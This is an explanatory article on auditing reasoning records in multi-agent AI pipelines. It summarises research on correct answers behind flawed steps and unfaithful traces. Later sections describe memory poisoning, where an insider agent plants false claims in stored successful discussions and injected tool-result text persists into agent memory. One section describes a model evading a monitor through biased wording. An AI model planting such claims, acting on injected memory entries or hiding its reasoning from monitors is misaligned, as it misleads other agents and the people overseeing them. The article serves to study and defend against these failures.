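# Auditing flawed reasoning records behind correct answers in AI agent pipelines

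## What an answer check leaves unexamined

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, reading the results and choosing the next call. As it works, the model drafts plans, notes down facts and reports to the next agent or person. A reasoning record is any of this intermediate writing that a system keeps or passes on, such as a scratchpad, a message between agents, an entry in a memory store or the transcript of a debate. A trace is the record that one model writes while working on one task.

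Agents are usually tested on their results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An outcome check, which looks only at the final answer or end state, is good at catching agents that falsely report success. It does not catch an agent that reaches the right result through a false statement, which other agents may later read and rely on.

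### Who writes the records and who reads them

A company might use three agents to handle its purchasing. The first opens the order, looks up the supplier, finds the purchasing rules and sends its findings to the second in a note. The second works out what the rules require and writes a recommendation. The third follows the recommendation and either releases the order or sends it to a manager. The system then stores the note and the recommendation so that the agents can use them for the next order.

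The next agent reads such a note within seconds and has little reason to open the documents behind it, since the note exists to save that work. Months later, a downstream agent (one that reads a record from another agent or an earlier task) may find the same note in the store. Developers may collect the traces as training data, and a human reviewer may open one after a complaint.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial pipeline of this kind. A lead agent plans a research job and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It sends out subagents to search the web, combines their findings, and passes everything to another agent that adds citations. For some kinds of output, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work as files and pass along only a reference,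 so that information isn't lost when agents restate it. Any mistake in the original file would still reach the later agents.

Storage across tasks adds a longer path. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates working memory, which holds what an agent needs for the task at hand, from experiential memory, which accumulates from one task to the next. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built an experiential memory that runs as a loop:

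1. When a task arrives, the system searches the store for the most similar past tasks and puts the lessons attached to them into the agent's instructions. This is retrieval from memory.
2. The agent does the task.
3. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text or actions, labels the run a success or a failure. It has no correct answer to compare with.
4. The system extracts lessons from the run and adds them to the store. Successful runs supply what Ouyang and colleagues call validated strategies.

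The loop raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. But the label in step 3 applies to the run as a whole, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) observes that a stored record preserves what happened without certifying that it was right. Wrong records can then cause errors in the tasks that retrieve them and, through those tasks, in later ones, which *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls error propagation.

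### An approval limit of 8,000 euros

Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for purchases above 10,000 euros, but the fact-gathering agent records the limit as 8,000. The second agent compares a 12,400-euro order with that limit and correctly concludes that it needs approval, and the third sends it to a manager. The outcome check passes, and the system stores the record as a success. Some weeks later, an order for 9,000 euros comes in. An agent retrieves the stored limit, and the order goes to a manager for approval it doesn't need.

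A premise is a statement in a record that later steps or readers may rely on. A record is corrupted if at least one of its premises or steps is false, unsupported or altered. The purchasing record was corrupted from the day the agent wrote it, but the fault was hidden because the corruption was answer-preserving, meaning the final answer was still correct.

A right answer gives only a little information about the recorded limit. If the agents compare figures correctly, sending the 12,400-euro order for approval shows that the recorded limit is below 12,400 euros, and rightly letting a 6,500-euro order straight through shows that it is at least 6,500. Any limit in that range fits both checks. The true limit and the false one lead to the same decision on every order up to 8,000 euros and every order above 10,000, so only an order between those amounts can expose the error.

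Let *p* be the share of orders in that band. If orders arrive independently of one another, the probability that *n* outcome checks in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one order in ten is in the band, 20 checks all pass with probability 0.9^20, about 12 percent, and it takes 29 checks for the probability to fall below 5 percent. If one order in a hundred is, 20 checks all pass 82 percent of the time, and it takes 299 checks to fall below 5 percent. By then, the store may have served the false limit to many agents.

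Running the same test more often does not help. For agents that must be consistent, Anthropic describes a stricter measure, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 0.75^3, or about 42 percent, chance of succeeding three times in a row. But an agent working from the 8,000-euro record would pass the test on the 12,400-euro order every time. The checker must also know the true limit. If it takes its reference answers from the same memory, the agent's wrong answer on the 9,000-euro order will pass too.

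### The case for judging by results

Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It therefore often advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, but in the same guide it also tells teams to read transcripts and to distrust scores until someone has done so.

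*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), a paper on tuning multi-agent workflows, goes further and argues that nobody can tell from an intermediate output alone whether it helps or harms. In its example, an agent has to select images for a later step. It first names two, which satisfies the step's condition, but neither image contains the required information and the final answer is wrong. After a revision, the agent replies that no image qualifies. This reply violates the condition, but it is accurate and leads to the right final answer.

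The example is evidence against grading a step by its form. It is much weaker evidence against checking whether the step is true, since an auditor with the images would have rejected the first output and accepted the second. Scope is also a problem, because *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* values a step by the outcome of its run, and a stored record remains after the run ends. The 8,000-euro figure did not harm the 12,400-euro order, but it harmed a different order weeks later, which no check on the first run could have detected.

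### Four properties that can come apart

A record can go wrong in more ways than the approval example shows. Four properties need separate checks: whether the answer is correct, whether each premise is true, whether each inference is valid (the step's conclusion follows from the information the agent had), and whether the trace is faithful (it reflects what actually produced the answer). *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, makes much the same distinctions because each failure calls for a different repair.

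In all three records below the agent concludes, correctly, that the 12,400-euro order needs approval.

| Reasoning in the record | Premises | Inference | Trace | Later order that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 8,000 euros and 12,400 is above it. | One false | Valid | Faithful | 9,000 euros, held up |
| The limit is 10,000 euros. This supplier's last order needed approval, so this one does too. | True | Invalid | Faithful | 3,000 euros from the same supplier, held up |
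| The limit is 10,000 euros and 12,400 is above it. (The model in fact followed a remark in the request: "this will need sign-off".) | True | Valid | Unfaithful | 12,400 euros with the remark "no sign-off needed", released |

The three faults also call for different evidence. An auditor needs the purchasing policy to find the first, because the reasoning seems sound without it. The auditor can find the second in the text by asking whether a supplier's previous order settles anything about this one. The text does not reveal the third, because every line is true and every step follows. The auditor has to run the agent again with the remark changed and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues insist on this kind of intervention because agreement between a trace and its answer cannot show that the trace produced the answer. The same experiment can also show that the first record correctly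 reports what the agent relied on, even though the figure is false. If the agent releases the order when 8,000 is replaced by 13,000, its original answer did depend on that figure.

A statement can also be true without being grounded. Grounding is support from evidence outside the record, such as a tool result or a source document. An agent that writes down 10,000 without opening the policy has a true premise with no grounding, and its next guess may be wrong. If the policy is missing, an auditor can neither confirm the figure nor call it false. Yu and colleagues label such claims "unknown" and warn against treating that label as a favourable verdict.

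A step-level audit labels each step or claim separately. The labels are usable, though less clear-cut than the table suggests. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently labeled 48 full traces, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences.

### Right answers with flawed steps in practice

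Correct answers with flawed reasoning behind them are common in at least one kind of system. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with models that look up documents before answering a question. In a variant whose training was based only on final answers, 40.3 percent of the 447 runs with a correct answer contained at least one flawed intermediate step. This result covers one system on one type of task, and the rate for a purchasing pipeline could be quite different.

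Runs like these become training data. A common method is to collect several traces for each question, sort them into preferred and rejected ones, and train the model towards the preferred. *PRO-Step* compared two ways of sorting. When only the final answer decided, 19.8 percent of the preferred traces had a correct answer but a flawed step. The share was 10.7 percent when a second model also scored the steps.

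LLM judges have the same difficulty when they are given only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check. For four of the six types of fault, the reply to the customer did not change. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these runs, depending on the type, but it flagged their fault-free twins just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model was given all the steps and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

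That setting was about as favourable to a judge as possible, because the faults were artificial and the prompt contained the company's written procedure. A judge without the purchasing policy could check each step of the 8,000-euro record and find no fault.

### Accident and planting

A false premise can get into a record by mistake, or someone can put it there deliberately, in which case it is a planted premise. Attempts to influence what assistants remember already occur outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to get favourable statements into the assistants' memories. The attempts were made by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, all ordinary businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figure is better evidence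 of companies' willingness to try this than of the damage done. Some of the statements may be true, but they have no support from anyone other than the seller.

The false figure in the purchasing record could have arisen in several ways. The fact-gathering agent may have opened last year's policy, or the policy of a subsidiary with a lower limit. A clerk may have mistyped the number in a document that the agent then copied correctly. Or somebody who wanted certain orders delayed may have edited the memory. The record contains the same words in every case, so an auditor who compares it with the policy reaches the same finding, that the premise is false. An audit of text can show that a premise is false or unsupported, but it will seldom show whether someone intended the error.

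The same caution applies to concluding that the model itself is deceptive. Yu and colleagues argue that a false statement, even one the model persists in, does not establish deception without evidence of goal-directed concealment, such as a test of how the model behaves when its incentives change. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier ape-language studies, calls for proof that an agent misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. An agent that takes a planted figure of 8,000 from memory and passes it on unchanged does not meet that standard, because it has no better figure to conceal.

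*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a case close to the purchasing pipeline. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy read the summary and decided. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording for some applicants. A close reading of one summary cannot show which explanation is right. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit but say that only further investigation could settle the question. Researchers would have to change the situation, including what the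 model has reason to believe, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

When a premise came from a person or another agent, the better evidence is usually its lineage, meaning who first stated the claim, what source they used, and who copied it. A log entry showing that someone changed 10,000 to 8,000 by hand is better evidence of motive than the sentence stating the premise, although the change could also be a typing mistake. Yu and colleagues point out that a clean lineage doesn't make a claim true. An agent that was authorized to write to the memory and cited the policy properly may still have copied the figure from the wrong line.

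## Why a wrong step can leave the answer right

The purchasing agents made the right decision on the 12,400-euro order because the order exceeds both the false limit of 8,000 euros and the true limit of 10,000. This is one of several ways a wrong step can leave the answer right. They show up differently in the record, and some are much harder to detect than others.

### The premise makes no difference to this question

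Suppose the note on the 12,400-euro order also wrongly states that the supplier's contract ends in March. The approval rule doesn't depend on contract dates, so the decision would be the same without that sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on written reasoning, gives a test for such statements. If the model reaches the same answer after someone replaces a statement with its negation, the statement was irrelevant to that answer.

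The false limit is a different case, because the agent did use it. Replacing 8,000 with 13,000 would reveal this by changing the answer. But an auditor who tried 9,000 would see no change, because 12,400 is above that too, and might conclude that the agent had ignored the limit.

### Two errors cancel

Suppose the 10,000-euro limit applies to prices before tax, and tax is 20 percent. An agent mistakenly records the limit as 12,000 euros, then mistakenly compares it with the price including tax. An order for 9,500 euros before tax comes to 11,400 with tax, which is below 12,000, so the agent correctly releases it. The two errors cancel on every order taxed at 20 percent, so checking the outcomes of those orders will never reveal either error.

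Two errors that cancel out cause trouble when one is used without the other. If the system stores the 12,000-euro limit and another agent compares it with prices before tax, an 11,000-euro order will go through without the approval it needs. It is hard to measure how often such pairs occur, because an experiment that checks only a trace's conclusion and the final answer would find both correct and miss the errors.

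### The model recovers without writing it down

Barez and colleagues describe an example of silent recovery in which a trace gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, the model adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter without mentioning the mistake.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguished silent from announced recovery in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They took correct solutions to maths word problems, altered a number in each, and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each altered number would have produced a wrong answer if the model had carried it through. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4 the larger error led to more announced recoveries and fewer silent ones, but in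 the other two most of the additional recoveries were silent. A model may therefore recover from even a glaring error without mentioning it in the record.

An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate of announced recovery in all three models but did little for recovery overall. It is an easy way to get more corrections into the text. Yee and colleagues read all the continuations themselves because they could not build an accurate LLM-based labeller, at least with 2024 models.

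In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured silent recovery in reasoning models, which write a long trace before giving a separate answer. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models derived from the larger DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each question, they started the model's trace with a short passage containing an arithmetic error, then let the model finish the trace and answer the question.

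In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. An error planted at the start of the reasoning trace adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The largest R1 model continues from this error to get 10 eggs and 20 dollars, and its trace ends there. It then redoes the sum in its final answer and correctly gives 18 dollars.

Silent recovery, in which a model gives the correct answer but leaves the error in the trace, was the usual result for the R1 models. It occurred in 55 to 78 percent of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 41 to 59 percent on the harder problems of MATH500. The R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent of GSM8K cases, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7 percent and recovered silently in 20.1 percent.

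Phan and colleagues tested two less interesting explanations. The models might have memorised the answers, since GSM8K is public and may have been in their training data, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers, names and settings. The models might also be ignoring the trace and solving the question from scratch, so the researchers either hid the question, leaving the model with only the corrupted trace, or made the answer begin with the words "Based on my thinking above".

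| Silent recovery on GSM8K, percent | R1, 8 billion | R1, 14 billion | R1, 32 billion | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 20.1 |
| Rewritten problems | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 48.7 |
| Question hidden | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 12.1 |
| Answer tied to the trace | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 12.2 |

The rewritten problems are good evidence against memorised answers. Hiding the question is less decisive because the trace still contains the question's numbers. In the duck example, the trace includes both egg counts, three and four, so a model can add them again without detecting that 6 was wrong.

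The researchers also trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the models' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe had to distinguish runs that recovered from a planted error from runs that did not, with the same kind of error in both groups. On GSM8K its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the activations came from the final answer passage, where the recovered runs were producing right answers and the others wrong ones. The probe may have picked up that difference rather than whether the model had detected the error.

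Phan and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They computed the average difference in activations between recovered runs and clean ones. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on the corrupted GSM8K problems from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. Something inside the model seems to contribute to recovery, but an auditor with only the stored text cannot examine it.

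In unaltered traces, a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 percent of runs. This is consistent with the 40.3 percent in *PRO-Step*, which counted correct answers with any flawed step behind them, while Phan and colleagues counted only traces that reached a wrong conclusion. Their figures also show that models seldom repair their own mistakes this way. When the 8-billion R1 model reached a wrong conclusion unprompted on GSM8K, it gave the right answer only about one time in nine. Recovery rates from planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how often models fix their own, probably because the planted errors were simple slips in questions the model could usually solve, whereas its own errors were concentrated in questions it could not.

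A reviewer can detect this kind of silent recovery by comparing the trace, which ends at 20 dollars, with the answer, which is 18 dollars. If the system stores only the trace, the reviewer sees only the wrong figure and cannot detect the recovery.

### The answer comes first and the reasoning afterwards

A model may also have the answer before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning is then a justification, and an error in it doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 but contained invented arithmetic. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. If the hint is correct, or if the model remembers the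 correct answer from training, the same process produces a right answer with made-up steps.

Models often fail to mention such influences. In tests also covered in the review, Chen and colleagues gave models hints and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers who caution that such tests can overstate how unfaithful traces are.

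For multi-step arithmetic, there is good evidence that a model usually does not reach the answer before it writes out the steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own GSM8K solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 2 percent of the time after one step, 27 percent after three and 56 percent after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4 percent correctly after the first step. It is more plausible that a model reaches the answer before the reasoning when the question asks for a well-known fact, which it can recall without working anything out.

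### A correct answer line outweighs the reasoning before it

In Garcia's main experiments, models read a finished solution and then give an answer, much as a downstream agent does. Many solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia tested all four combinations of correct or wrong reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line, using 300 GSM8K problems per combination for one model and 150 for the other.

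| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, percent correct | Qwen3-8B, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Wrong reasoning lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points or more even when the reasoning was correct. The models still made some use of the reasoning, since correct steps led them to the right answer in a good share of the cases with a wrong answer line. But an agent that reads a record with corrupted steps and a correct conclusion will usually repeat the conclusion. Its answer then passes the next outcome check too, and the faulty steps stay in the record.

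Whether a model repeats a wrong answer depends partly on where that answer appears and on the model's size. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in 59 percent of cases when that answer was in the last line, but in only 2 percent when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. With the answer in the last line and the format unchanged, the rate fell to 6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family and 1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the 14-billion-parameter model in the newer Qwen3 family still followed the wrong line 48 percent of the time, so size alone does not explain the results. Garcia did not test any model above 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

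In Garcia's tests, a 7-billion-parameter R1 model followed the wrong line 98 percent of the time. This is in some tension with the results of Phan and colleagues, whose R1 models often gave the right answer after a trace that ended in a wrong one. One possible reason for the difference is that Phan's models wrote out a new solution after the trace, which let them redo the sum.

The answer line also creates a problem for earlier corruption studies, in which researchers damage one part of a solution and take the drop in accuracy as a measure of how much the answer depends on that part. The line can make the last steps seem more important than they are. Garcia reconstructed the method of one such study, by Lanham and colleagues, with Qwen 2.5-3B. Damage to the last third of the solution cut accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while damage to the first or middle third had no effect. When Garcia removed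 the sentence that stated the answer and left all the reasoning in place, damage to the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, and damage to the middle third lowered it slightly more.

So the original test had mostly located the answer line. Garcia used different models and data from Lanham and colleagues, so the result does not refute their study, but it does show how far a sentence of formatting can move the outcome. It is also a warning about training labels for individual steps that developers compute from final answers. Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies:

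- measure how often the model is right from the question alone
- record where in the solution the answer appears
- damage the beginning, middle and end separately

### Testing whether an answer depends on a step

A dependence test is meant to show whether a step contributed to an answer. The auditor keeps the trace up to that step, replaces the step with one that contradicts it, lets the model continue, and compares the new answer with the old one.

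In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied this to an agent based on GPT-4o, changing the first step of each trace to contradict the original. A second model rated the similarity *S* of the original and new answers from 0 to 1. The score for dependence is 1 − *S*, so an answer that stays the same scores 0. Answers stayed essentially the same in 92 percent of general-knowledge cases and 96 percent of science cases, but in only 20 percent of mathematical cases. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer (*S* = 0.97). The pattern fits Garcia's finding that models do not have the answers to multi-step sums in advance.

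The percentages are shaky. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the overall rate of 76.7 percent comes from 30 traces. That is too few to produce those three percentages, unless the test used some traces more than once.

A more basic problem is how to interpret an unchanged answer. Khanzadeh counts every one as a violation of faithfulness and calls the traces "Reasoning Theater", but also reports in the same paper that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. If an agent reads a false statement, rejects it and says so, its trace reflects its reasoning rather well. An unchanged answer may mean that the agent never used the step, or that it noticed the replacement was false, and only the steps after the replacement can show which.

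von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did look at the continuations. They made seven kinds of change to the traces of nine open reasoning models, among them a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and a harmless paraphrase. They made each change at five points in the trace and sampled eight continuations every time, which guards against reading too much into a chance result. The problems, in mathematics, science and logic, were ones that all the models had solved before. In most settings nearly all the problems still came out right in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

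Recovery here was often explicit. After an invented fact about multiplying by 9, one model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15 percent of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. That share jumped after a change to the trace and returned to normal within about five sentences. A reader of such a record can see both the false statement and its retraction.

This differs greatly from the results of Phan and colleagues, whose R1 models rarely corrected themselves in writing. The way the altered text was written may explain part of the difference. Phan's models had to continue from an opening that another model had supplied, while von Recum and colleagues mostly left the model's own earlier reasoning in place. When they paraphrased everything up to the chosen point, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7 percent, both in the paraphrase and in what the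 model wrote next. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it left the content intact. This is a concern for pipelines that summarise or tidy their records, because the rewriting may remove the sentences that marked a statement as doubtful.

### When models adopt a false figure

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, got nearly the opposite result, which they call "Compromising Thought". They changed digits in the calculated results of complete, correct traces, then gave each trace back to a model with the question, presenting the trace as the model's own previous thought. The models had already shown they could solve the problems. In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 worked through correct partial sums and then wrote down the altered product, although its last two numbers added up to something else.

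On word problems with a single changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 means full resistance to the false figure and 1 means full adoption. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, and o3-mini scored 0.50. There were only six problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering on three of them, so the scores are weak evidence of how common the effect is. They do show that models capable of the calculation can still adopt a false figure.

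Several differences from the study by von Recum and colleagues could explain the contrast. Cui and colleagues changed the concluding figures, where Garcia found models most easily misled. Their traces were also finished, so the model was reviewing a result rather than working towards one. It often reviewed hastily, in some cases cutting its reasoning time by more than 60 percent. The changes were also tiny. The altered product was off by one million in a total of about 160 trillion, which is too little for a rough estimate to catch. Models detected the tampering more often when the discrepancy was larger, as Yee and colleagues also found.

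Telling DeepSeek-R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong reduced its score on the word problems only to 0.83. Making its answer begin by saying that the thinking was wrong reduced the score to 0.50, but this defence can be used only when someone already suspects the record. On a multiplication problem, the same defence sometimes left DeepSeek-R1 with more wrong digits than before.

The situation of an agent that receives another agent's finished note is closer to Cui's experiment than to a model being interrupted in the middle of its own work. The good recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence that a downstream agent will catch a wrong figure in a note, particularly one that is only slightly off.

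### A premise that nobody has used yet

A dependence test covers one model's answer to one question. If a reasoning record falsely states that the supplier's contract ends in March, an auditor can replace March with any other month, rerun the approval decision as often as they like, and get the same result every time. The auditor can then correctly conclude that the approval did not depend on the date.

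The false sentence is still in the record, though. Another agent that later has to decide whether to look for a new supplier may take the date from the note. Deleting every statement that fails a dependence test would also remove true facts that later tasks need, so the auditor has to open the contract and check the date.

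## What later agents take over from shared memory

Suppose the purchasing system saves the whole note on the 12,400-euro order, including the false limit and the wrong contract date. Three things must happen before either statement can mislead a later agent. The system has to store the note, a later search has to retrieve it, and the agent that reads it has to follow it. The share of later tasks that go wrong this way is the product of three rates:

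P(wrong) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(followed | retrieved)

The bar means "given that", so each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. If a system stores 90 percent of such notes and retrieves half of the stored ones for the task where they could mislead the agent, and the agent follows 40 percent of the retrieved ones, then 18 percent of those tasks go wrong. Halving any one of these rates halves the share of tasks that go wrong.

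Many systems never test the claim itself. They store the note because the order went to the right place, and they retrieve it because a new order resembles the old one. The agent then reads the claim as part of a job that the team got right.

### A planted claim in a successful record

Ahn and Chang (2026) measured all three rates in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. Three agents debate each question for two rounds and decide by majority vote. They work through ten questions and then a target question. After each question, the system saves the full discussion if the team's answer matches the answer key. Before each new question, it shows all three agents the three most similar saved discussions.

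One of the agents is an insider that tries to get the team to give a particular wrong answer to the target question. It cannot edit the store or the other agents' messages. In up to three of the ten earlier questions, it helps the team reach the right answer but adds a false statement that matters only for the target question and is designed to leave the earlier answer correct.

The questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro requires multi-step reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each and counted only those the agent team got right without an attack, which left 83 from MMLU-Pro, 83 from TruthfulQA and 67 from MedMCQA. All agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

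| Benchmark | Store | Stored, % | Retrieved if stored, % | Followed if retrieved, % | Overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Simple | 98.8 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 32.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | G-Memory | 95.1 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 22.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Simple | 100.0 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA | G-Memory | 98.7 | 51.3 | 67.5 | 34.2 |
| MedMCQA | Simple | 98.5 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| MedMCQA | G-Memory | 94.7 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 39.5 |

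The simple store compared every answer with the key, a better outcome check than most real systems could have, but it still saved the planted claim in nearly every case.

G-Memory is a published memory system that organises past discussions and returns only one of them, along with a few general lessons. Its main benefit here was that the planted claim came up about half as often. The team did not obviously lose useful experience as a result. Without an attack, the team scored 81, 79 and 76 percent on the three benchmarks with G-Memory, against 83, 83 and 67 percent with the simple store.

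### The same claim with and without a record behind it

Ahn and Chang also had the insider make the false claim directly during the debate on the target question, with nothing planted in memory. In another variant, the planted record was in memory, but an honest agent replaced the insider for the target question.

| Target answers changed to the insider's choice, simple store, % | Claim made directly | Record alone | Record and insider |
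|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| MedMCQA | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

On TruthfulQA, the record alone misled three honest agents more than three times as often as an insider arguing the point directly. Ahn and Chang attribute this to the claim's apparent origin. Agents can dispute a teammate's assertion, but a stored record looks like part of the team's own successful experience. The instructions encouraged that reading by telling agents that the system had kept each record because the team had reached a verified successful outcome.

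The experiment does not isolate that explanation, though. Agents saw the stored claim before writing their first answer, but heard the insider's direct claim only in the second round, when they already had an answer to defend. The stored claim could also appear in up to three retrieved records at once. Showing agents the same records without the assurance of success would separate these effects, but Ahn and Chang did not test this.

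Measurements on a second model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, suggest that timing could matter. Honest agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61 after reading the record and before any discussion. When the insider made the claim directly, the average was 0.03 in the second round.

Some agents recognised the problem and followed the record anyway. When asked who said "Let them eat cake", one agent wrote that there was no reliable evidence that Marie Antoinette did, then chose her because the stored guidance covered the question. Another correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78, then chose $4,738.42, the figure the guidance supported. A reviewer reading these traces could see the conflict.

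The percentages depend on a setting that favoured the attacker. The insider knew the order of the tasks and the target question in advance, and every question was multiple choice. TruthfulQA offered only two options, so any mistake on the target counted as a success for the attack. Ahn and Chang ran each condition once, so the chance variation is unknown. However, Gemma gave the insider's answer in 88 to 93 percent of cases with the simple store, so the small model does not fully explain the results.

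### What an auditor found afterwards

Ahn and Chang then had a somewhat larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, audit four discussions from each attacked run: the three in which the insider had tried to plant the claim, and the target discussion. The auditor gave each discussion a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flagged any that scored above 50. An attack now counted as successful only if the team gave the wrong answer and the auditor flagged none of the four discussions.

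| Simple store, % | Attack success before audit | Attack success after audit | Runs flagged at an earlier question | Runs flagged at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 45.8 | 33.7 | 21.7 |
| MedMCQA | 79.1 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 19.4 |

The auditor caught about half of the successful attacks on MMLU-Pro and only 15 percent on MedMCQA. An MMLU-Pro question often contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a false claim contradicts calculations in the same transcript. An auditor has to know the drug to see that a claim about it is false, because the transcript may contain no contradiction, as with the 8,000-euro limit.

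The success rates after the audit also overstate how well it protects memory. A flag at the target question comes after the team has given the wrong answer. Only flags at earlier questions could have kept the claim out of the store, and MedMCQA had almost none. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An auditor that flagged a third of all runs at random would match the 33.7 percent on TruthfulQA.

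An agent that can recalculate an answer won't necessarily rely on its own result. On MMLU-Pro, the attack worked in 32.5 percent of cases with GPT-5.4-nano and 87.8 percent with Gemma. Ahn and Chang ran Gemma with its thinking mode off, which may explain some of the difference.

### The same stages in tool-using agents

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text through five memory systems used by agents that handle email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The text appeared once, in the result of a tool call, and tried to change how the agent behaved in later tasks. An example is a made-up user preference for forwarding invoices. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, before the researchers tuned the text to each memory system:

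| Memory system | Runs that stored the text, % | Later tasks that retrieved it, % | Acted on when retrieved, % | Later tasks affected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 |

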